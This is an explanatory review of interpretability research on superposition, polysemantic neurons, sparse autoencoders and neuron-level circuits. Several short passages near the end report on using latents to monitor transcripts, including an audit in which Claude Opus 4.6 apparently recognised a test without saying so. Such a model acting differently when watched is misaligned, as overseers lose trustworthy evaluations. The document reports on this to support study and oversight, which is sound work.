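Each column of *W*, written *W*<sub>*i*</sub>, is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. To read the feature back, the network multiplies *h* by the same column, adds a bias *b*<sub>*i*</sub>, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance *I*<sub>*i*</sub> of each feature:

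*L* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *I*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>)²

If the network has no ReLU, the best it can do is keep the *m* most important features and drop the rest. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a formula adapted from earlier work on linear networks, in which the loss is roughly:

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *I*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − ‖*W*<sub>*i*</sub>‖²)² + Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *I*<sub>*j*</sub>(*W*<sub>*j*</sub> · *W*<sub>*i*</sub>)²

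The first sum shrinks when the network represents more features. The second grows when two features have overlapping directions, because the presence of one then changes the reading of the other, an effect called interference. In a linear network, interference always cancels any gain from fitting in an extra feature. With a ReLU, however, interference does no harm when it pushes the reading of an absent feature below zero.

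The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store the features in opposite directions, as *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, so that a positive value means feature 1 and a negative value means feature 2. This fails only when both are present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error for features that are either on or off. If each is on with probability *p*, independently of the other, dropping one feature gives an average squared error of *p*, and sharing the dimension gives 2*p*². Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.05, it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. A linear readout of *h* can't explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

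Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and didn't store the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, they stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

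### Working through the pentagon

Suppose that five equally important features are each either on (1) or off (0), and that their directions point from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72°, or 0.309. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.809.

A feature that is on by itself should give a reading of 1 for itself and 0 for its neighbours. If *L* is the squared length of each column and *b* is the bias, this requires *L* + *b* = 1 and 0.309*L* + *b* = 0, which gives *L* = 1.447 and *b* = −0.447. When only feature A is on, the readings are then:

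- A: 1.447 − 0.447 = 1
- its neighbours B and E: 0.447 − 0.447 = 0
- C and D: −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618, which ReLU turns into 0

The network recovers all five values perfectly from two numbers. But neither number means anything simple:

| Feature that is on | Angle | First number in *h* | Second number in *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.20 | 0 |
| B | 72° | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| C | 144° | −0.97 | 0.71 |
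| D | 216° | −0.97 | −0.71 |
| E | 288° | 0.37 | −1.14 |

The first number responds to all five features and the second to four of them, so both are polysemantic. Rotating the pentagon would change which features each number responds to, but couldn't give each number a single meaning, because five directions can't line up with two axes.

If each feature is on 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, then about 77 percent of cases have no features on and about 20 percent have exactly one. Only about 2.3 percent have two or more, and the result then depends on which features are on. If A and its neighbour B are both on, the network outputs 1.447 for each, which is too high but not misleading. If A and C are on, it fails to detect either and outputs 0.447 for B, which is off. Similarly, the distributed patterns for "dog" and "cat" could combine to look like something else.

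Mistakes this bad are still worth making if they are rare enough. The pentagon's average squared error, summed over the five features, is about 0.03. A network that stored two features perfectly and always guessed the average for the other three would have an error of about 0.14. But if each feature were on half the time, the pentagon's error would be about 1.5, twice that of the network that stored only two features.

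The recovery is exact only because the features are on or off. A feature with a value of 0.5 would give a reading of 0.28, because the bias that removes interference also shrinks the signal. Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on values between 0 and 1, so the networks learned a negative bias closer to zero, which left some interference. These networks also formed a regular pentagon when each feature was active 5 percent of the time.

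### Phase changes and regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues borrowed both vocabulary and mathematics from physics. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how common the features were and making the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Each network dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp, so the team drew them as a phase diagram, like the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam.

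The comparison is partly justified. When the team calculated the loss for each of the three solutions, the best one changed abruptly where the loss curves crossed, much as happens at a first-order phase transition. But they used "phase change" to mean any discontinuous change, whereas physicists usually define phase transitions for systems with infinitely many parts. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then found an exact solution for a version without biases, in which some of the solutions shifted smoothly into each other. He also found a fourth outcome, in which two common and important features point the same way and the network confuses them.

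Larger networks produced surprisingly regular geometry. With 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the team measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

*D*<sub>*i*</sub> = ‖*W*<sub>*i*</sub>‖² / Σ<sub>*j*</sub>(*Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> · *W*<sub>*j*</sub>)²

Here *Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> is *W*<sub>*i*</sub> scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at fractions that match particular shapes: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other would arrange themselves on a sphere. When the features are identical and very sparse and there is no bias, minimising the loss is a problem of this kind.

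Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were "too elegant to be true" and might be peculiar to their toy model. Later work suggests they were right to be cautious. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studied a similar model with a quadratic activation function, which tended to put features into one large shared block instead of many small shapes. In both models, when features are sparse enough, the most important ones get their own dimensions, moderately important ones share dimensions, and the least important are not represented.

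Real features also tend to occur together, unlike the independent ones in most of these experiments. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage from a Wikipedia collection. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if their directions overlap, the interference can be useful because each word helps the network reconstruct the other.

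With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by subject and type. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle. Researchers had already found similar clusters and circles in language models, but the earlier toy models didn't explain them. The regular polygons seem to depend on features being interchangeable, which is true of gas molecules but not of words.

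### Why so many directions fit

Layers in large models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for superposition than a two-dimensional picture suggests. A space with *m* dimensions can hold only *m* directions at exact right angles, but when *m* is large, it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For random directions, about half of these products are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel. In *m* dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/√*m*, which is 0.71 for two dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000.

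Larger overlaps become extremely rare. In *m* dimensions, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2*e*<sup>−*m*ε²/2</sup>. Since *N* directions form about *N*²/2 pairs, someone could draw roughly *e*<sup>*m*ε²/4</sup> directions before expecting to find a pair that overlaps by more than this. With 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is *e*<sup>25</sup>, or about 72 billion directions, with nearly every pair between 84 and 96 degrees apart.

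However, a network can't necessarily use 72 billion features, because small amounts of interference add up when many are active at once. Shi and colleagues report that the number of dimensions a single linear readout needs grows almost with the square of the number of features active together. More elaborate methods from compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, need dimensions only in proportion to the number of active features. Results from compressed sensing also limit the toy model. If every feature has a fixed chance of being active, adding features means more are active at once, so the number the network can store grows only in proportion to its dimensions, by a factor that depends on sparsity.

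### When single neurons should mean something

The two numbers in the pentagon network were not really neurons in the usual sense. Rotating *h* by any angle, and the columns of *W* to match, would leave the network's outputs exactly the same, so there was no reason to expect either number to have a meaning of its own.

This changes if a function such as ReLU acts on each number in the layer separately. A rotation before the ReLU then generally changes what the network computes, so the individual axes matter. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. The MLP neurons of a transformer and the units of a convolutional network have one. Word embeddings don't, and neither does a transformer's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

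A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues tested this by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, neurons began to represent several, and some networks had both kinds of neuron. This experiment has a weakness because the hidden ReLU did nothing useful for the task. If the hidden layer had a bias, the network would therefore shift its neurons into the range where ReLU has no effect.

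The team therefore chose a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each input. A network can do this with two neurons per feature, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Without superposition, 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. Given 100 sparse features, the 40-neuron network learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40. For real networks, this result matters more than the pentagon because it shows that a layer can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

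Many of the neurons in these networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mixture. Someone who labelled the neuron from its top ten examples would choose a sensible label but miss its other features. This may be one reason so many labels for language-model neurons look convincing but fail when researchers test them on a wider range of text.

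### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in a neuron, and superposition is one explanation for it, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Shi and colleagues, following Prieto and colleagues, define superposition without reference to neurons. Under this definition, a set of features is in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder can recover all of them to a chosen accuracy.

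**Rotation** is the simplest alternative. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. If the features have values *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, the neurons' values are (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)/√2. Both neurons are polysemantic, even though the features don't interfere with each other and the layer has enough dimensions for both. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis.

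In neuroscience, "distributed" can describe a code with or without superposition, so anyone who thinks in those terms can easily miss the difference. Every cell in a population can help represent every feature without the population representing more features than it has cells. Mixed selectivity, in which brain cells respond to combinations of things, is different from both. Its supposed advantage is that it increases the number of dimensions in the population's activity, which lets a simple readout make more distinctions, whereas superposition fits many features into few dimensions.

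Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. A network starts training with random weights, so for each feature, some neuron happens to correlate with it most strongly, and training tends to strengthen that correlation. If the same neuron correlates most strongly with both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both, even if other neurons are free.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a 2023 research report, shows in a toy network that one neuron can come to represent unrelated features even when there are at least as many neurons as features. A penalty on activations pulls all weights towards zero equally hard, while the benefit of representing a feature strengthens large weights more than small ones, so each feature ends up represented by only one neuron. With *m* neurons, any two features have a 1/*m* chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. In about half of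 these collisions, the two weights have opposite signs, so the network can distinguish the features and training doesn't separate them. For *n* features, this predicts about *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic neurons. A network with 256 features and 1,024 neurons should have about 16, even though it has four neurons for every feature. The experiments closely matched this prediction.

Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer found that changing how toy networks were initialised and trained could remove polysemantic neurons, in some cases apparently without making the networks perform worse. This suggests that not all polysemanticity is necessary for good performance. However, their training data contained only one feature at a time, and a reader of their report objected that the effect might largely disappear if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that unrelated features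 rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that somebody should test this.

**Unfamiliar concepts** are a third possibility. Someone who had never heard of mammals might think that a neuron responding to bats, whales and mice was polysemantic. Some neurons in InceptionV1 puzzled Olah and colleagues until they realised that each one responded to fine detail on one side of its patch of the image and smooth texture on the other. This helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

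A neuron in a language model that fires on both river banks and savings banks may just be detecting the word "bank", not combining two unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that shared words account for much of the apparent polysemanticity in language models. Methods that count the concepts a neuron responds to, without checking whether the inputs share a word, will exaggerate how much superposition there is.

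### What the toy models leave open

The toy models show that ordinary training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions, recover them and compute with them. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the results, so a coding mistake is unlikely to explain them. Redwood also found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, which is a reason to trust the existence of superposition more than its details.

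But the experiments assumed the conditions that make superposition useful. There were more features than dimensions, the features were sparse, and each was a single number that the network could store along a line. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably occur in real models, but they were much less sure about the geometry. Researchers have since found that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, which the original toy model doesn't cover.

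Superposition in a network doesn't explain why any particular neuron is polysemantic. Many researchers now consider it settled that neural networks linearly represent more concepts than they have neurons, and *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) cites "ample evidence" for this. Even if they are right, a layer with thousands of features in superposition could still contain neurons that are polysemantic by chance, or that respond to a single concept nobody has recognised. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

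Some experiments suggest that crowding matters. In 2026 Kong and colleagues split neurons into several smaller ones with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On logic tasks, this made neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy. The gains were largest where the most features had been sharing neurons. Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their neurons for each input and so can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test of this and found none.

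Each cause calls for a different remedy. Adding neurons would relieve crowding, but in the toy model of chance collisions, the collisions would continue until the number of neurons approached the square of the number of features. If features are only rotated, the right rotation would separate them, and if the concept is just unfamiliar, there is nothing to separate. Most researchers assumed the cause was superposition and turned to sparse autoencoders, which look for more directions than a layer has neurons. They may have given up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

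## Replacing neurons with learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It learns a set of directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons, and adding up a few of them approximately reproduces the layer's activations on any input. If neurons are hard to interpret because of superposition, these directions should correspond to the features the layer has packed into its neurons.

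### How a sparse autoencoder works

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the layer's activations, *x*, into a longer list of numbers, *f*, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation of *x*:

*f* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

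Here σ is a function such as ReLU. The entries of *f* are called latents. Each latent has its own column in *W*<sub>dec</sub>, which is a direction in the original layer, and together these columns make up the dictionary. Training minimises:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. *S* is often the sum of the latents' values. A later design, the TopK SAE, drops this penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input.

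The encoder does the same job as the last step of the pentagon network, which recovered five features from two numbers. But the SAE isn't given the features' directions and has to learn them from a large number of activations, much as sparse coding models in visual neuroscience learned their components from photographs.

Like neurons, latents don't come with labels, so researchers interpret both with the same methods. They can also steer the model by adding a positive or negative multiple of a latent's direction to the activations while the model runs, then observe how the output changes.

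Anthropic's early results made this approach very popular. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. One of the researchers scored neurons and latents for interpretability, and the median score out of 14 was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the team set it to a very high value, Claude described itself as the bridge. For 82 percent of the latents, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation with the latent above 0.3, so most latents were not just copies of individual neurons.

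### One direction, one concept

Researchers who switched from neurons to SAE features kept most of the old assumption, changing "one neuron, one concept" to "one direction, one concept". Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members don't break down into anything simpler).

This mattered for safety as well as theory. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, recall the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and then check, for instance, that it would never lie. That check would give little assurance if another run of the same method produced a different list.

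In 2024 Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that researchers were relying on a stronger hypothesis than their evidence supported. He accepted that networks represent many features as directions. The stronger hypothesis is that networks represent everything this way, and that people can understand each direction in isolation. A big enough dictionary would completely describe the network only if this hypothesis were true.

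Some of Smith's objections are about which concepts count as simple. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a combination of breeds, so it isn't obvious whether a network should have a direction for dogs, for greyhounds or for both. Others are about variables that a computation needs but that don't correspond to anything in its input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. Such a variable has a clear role inside the program but would probably look meaningless from its top examples.

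He also argued that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it has searched a huge number of continuations, and the reason for that preference may not be stored anywhere in the system. If a language model pursued a goal without representing it, through many separate habits that happened to favour it, a search for the "goal feature" could find nothing.

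These arguments cast doubt on the strong hypothesis but don't refute it, since nobody has shown that language models do much that their directions don't reflect. Smith himself worked on SAEs and thought they could be useful even if the hypothesis was false.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that a dictionary's contents depend on its size. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits, and one for text encoded this way. This is called feature splitting, and it would be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail.

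Absorption is more troublesome. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an SAE with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". "Lion" should activate both. But if the direction for "lion" also encodes that the word starts with L, the SAE can reconstruct the activations with one latent instead of two, which the sparsity penalty rewards. The first latent then responds to most words that start with L but not to "lion". Someone who labelled it from its top examples would have no reason to suspect that it misses "lion".

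The same pressure can merge concepts that are independent of each other. Leask and colleagues borrow an example from Smith in which a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger SAE can instead learn nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and both have a value of 1. The sparsity penalty for using separate latents is 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs a value of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ, and it reconstructs the activations just as well. The penalty therefore favours a "blue square" latent even if the network never treats the combination as a unit.

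Leask and colleagues tested whether real SAEs do this by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest direction in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (1 means identical directions, and 0 means directions at right angles). Adding unmatched latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

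The team then trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 directions in a larger dictionary, treating each direction as an activation to reconstruct. The meta-SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

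This is good evidence that many latents have readable parts, but weaker evidence that they consist only of those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions. A network might also have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction is close to those for scientists and Germany because that arrangement is useful, just as "December" and "Christmas" overlapped in the toy model of word counts.

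### The best case for a true list

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers the most careful defence of the idea that a true list of features exists. It assumes that a network's activations are exactly *f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*), where *A* contains *M* directions and at most *K* of them are active on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that two different sparse combinations never produce the same activations.

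They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can do the same job as efficiently. Any dictionary with fewer directions would need at least twice as many active at once on some inputs, and no dictionary of any size could work with fewer than *K* active. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person wants to describe a tree in a field and needs another invented word to remove the sidewalk.

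This theorem doesn't cover the nine coloured shapes, which need only one active latent each instead of two. It requires features to occur in every combination and at independently varying strengths, and the shapes don't vary enough. If squares could be faintly or intensely blue, a single "blue square" direction couldn't reproduce them all. The theorem therefore applies to a language model only to the extent that the model's features combine freely, and words in real text don't combine very freely.

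A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every feature. Under weaker conditions, and with the right level of sparsity, such a dictionary should recover the most common features first and keep them as it grows. A general feature that has split should also reappear once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its more specific versions.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70 percent had matches in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents, while principal components from the same collections mostly shared none. However, some general features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones.

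These results are hard to explain if dictionaries are arbitrary. But they are better evidence for a common core of features than for a complete list, because 70 percent of 4,000 latents is only about 2,800, or 2 percent of the largest dictionary. The experiments also covered only embedding models, whereas most of the evidence against canonical features comes from models that generate text.

### What changes with the random seed

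The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. If there is one true set of features, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity, and counted a matched pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

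Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained separately on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Even when nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the SAE it was compared with had no similar latent.

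In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently each individual latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent in one SAE had a match in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of them. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.

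| Type of SAE (average active latents) | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty (62) | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK (32) | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK (64) | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each latent (58) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

This looks much better than 30 or 42 percent, but the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. The type of SAE also makes a large difference. The most reproducible SAEs in the table have the least accurate reconstructions, so stability alone is not a reason to prefer them.

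Removing the unstable latents affected GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable ones. The effect was small even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for their lower activity. Unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings. Stable latents were also active more than twice as often, which fits the prediction that SAEs recover common features first. The pattern was less clear in Paulo and Belrose's results, where the rarest latents were usually unshared but so were many common ones.

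A latent can fail to reappear in another run because the SAE represents the same activity using different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data with 100 known features to show how this could happen. Eighty features had their own directions in 32 dimensions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was much easier to recover.

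Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. A simple classifier trained on one run to identify unstable latents by their directions worked almost as well on other runs, so these latents occupy roughly the same region each time. But the region's effective dimension is about 60 percent of the layer's, and even unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal. So the evidence that the runs share a region is stronger than the evidence that the region has a simple structure.

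The team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Very few latents were stable, yet the explanations for many still scored highly. A readable latent may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned. Checking whether the latent reappears takes little effort and catches some of these cases.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

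The days of the week are the standard example of a concept that a single direction can't represent. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a group of SAE latents in GPT-2 reconstructs the seven days as points around a circle. They also found circles in larger models, where moving an activation around the circle changed the model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

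No single direction can represent the days of the week as a cycle. If the days are spaced evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart with Monday at 0 degrees, then Tuesday and Sunday have the same value (0.62) along the axis through Monday, as do Wednesday and Saturday (−0.22) and Thursday and Friday (−0.90). A second axis separates the days in each pair. Adding two days is then a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

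An SAE could still give each day its own easily labeled latent. But a list of these latents would not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, and the arithmetic depends on that order. An SAE could also place its directions at different points around the circle in each run, so individual latents would be unstable even though the circle stayed the same.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025, describes a longer calculation of this kind. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track how many characters are already on the line. The researchers found latents that each responded to a range of counts, and these ranges overlapped. The model represented the counts along a continuous curve that lay mostly in six dimensions, with nearby counts at nearby points. Attention heads, the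 parts of a transformer that move information between words, twisted this curve so that the model could compare the current count with the line width.

Each latent marked a real stretch of the curve, and the researchers used the latents to find the curve. But a list of latents for "about 20 characters" and "about 30 characters" wouldn't explain how the model works out how much room is left. Curves and circles are strong evidence against "one direction, one concept". They don't rule out the weaker claim, because many other concepts may still have a direction each.

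### Results on practical tasks

SAEs could still be useful even if their dictionaries were neither unique nor complete. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by using SAEs to detect harmful requests, including kinds that hadn't appeared in training, and reported disappointing results in March 2025. SAEs had seemed well suited to the task because a latent for a general concept such as harmful intent ought to work on unfamiliar examples.

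The team trained a linear probe, a much simpler method that finds a single direction separating harmful from harmless requests in labelled examples. It worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar requests. Detectors built from a few SAE latents did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs on conversations narrowed but didn't close the gap. The team concluded that improving SAEs should be a lower priority, partly because SAEs had rarely beaten simple methods on other practical tasks either. They still considered SAEs helpful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

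The probe is itself a direction, so the experiment supports the idea that the model represents harmful intent along a direction. The dictionary failed to find a good one because it was trained without labels to reconstruct all of the model's activations at once.

Some of the trouble may come from what SAEs leave out. The largest GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues tested, with 98,304 latents, avoided 98 percent of the damage that replacing the activations with zeros would have done to the model's predictions. Replacing a layer with zeros does so much damage that the remaining 2 percent could still include much of what distinguishes a capable model from a mediocre one. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even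 a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate is rough, and several SAE designs are newer.

### What SAEs are used for in 2026

Anthropic's researchers now use SAEs mostly to investigate particular behaviours. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Circuits Updates*. Researchers find a worrying transcript and look for active latents that might explain it, such as one related to distress or to the model recognising that it is being tested. They can then monitor other transcripts for the same latents or trace how the latents affect each other.

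An SAE's output can be impractical to read because the SAE processes one token at a time. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, and many of them concern grammar or the choice of a particular word. Der and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. In one example, a chatbot said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the SAE trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles. When a language model compared the two types, it chose the averaged latents as the better full description of a turn 77 percent of the time. However, they were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from (74 percent, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary latents).

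Labels remain a weak point, as they were for neurons. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two latents that both seemed to mean "green". The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that also learns a dictionary. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other did nothing. The second latent turned out to concern colour codes in computer programs. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing that latent made it give the code for blue.

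The team then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to work out which latent in each of ten groups of similar-looking latents would affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the examples that most activated each latent. It did better when it was also told which later latents each one influenced, but its best score was 0.355. What activates a latent is apparently a poor guide to what it does, even when its label looks right.

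SAEs also have competitors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description can be whole sentences, so the method doesn't need a fixed list of features. Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model appeared to recognise a test without mentioning it. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version of the Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*. This tool reads concepts from a model's middle layers without training a sparse dictionary.

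The two companies that did most to promote SAEs have become less interested in decomposing a whole network. Smith, Neel Nanda and their colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions they could test directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-standing aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The main reasons were practical. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and recent incidents had created a need to find out why models misbehave.

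Neither change of priorities shows whether a network has a true set of features. Cammarata draws a different lesson from the trouble with dictionaries. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the original neurons were already readable enough, and that training a second network to replace them was mostly unnecessary.

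## The case that single neurons are readable after all

Researchers who traced detailed circuits through language models had mostly built them from SAE latents, because they assumed that circuits of neurons would be too large to study. Arora and colleagues, of Stanford and the research lab Transluce, tested this assumption in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. After changing how they measured neurons, they found that circuits of neurons were as small and as accurate as circuits of latents.

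### Circuits built from neurons

The main test was subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have", not "has". The team measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb, then looked for a small set of units that could account for the preference.

Let *m*(*M*) be the preference in the intact model. Let *m*(*C*) be the preference when every unit outside the circuit stays at its average value, *m*(*C̄*) the preference when only the circuit's units do, and *m*(∅) the preference when all units do. Two scores then describe the circuit:

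faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

completeness = (*m*(*C̄*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose *m*(*M*) is 4 and *m*(∅) is 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and removing it leaves 0.2, its faithfulness is 0.95 and its completeness is 0.05.

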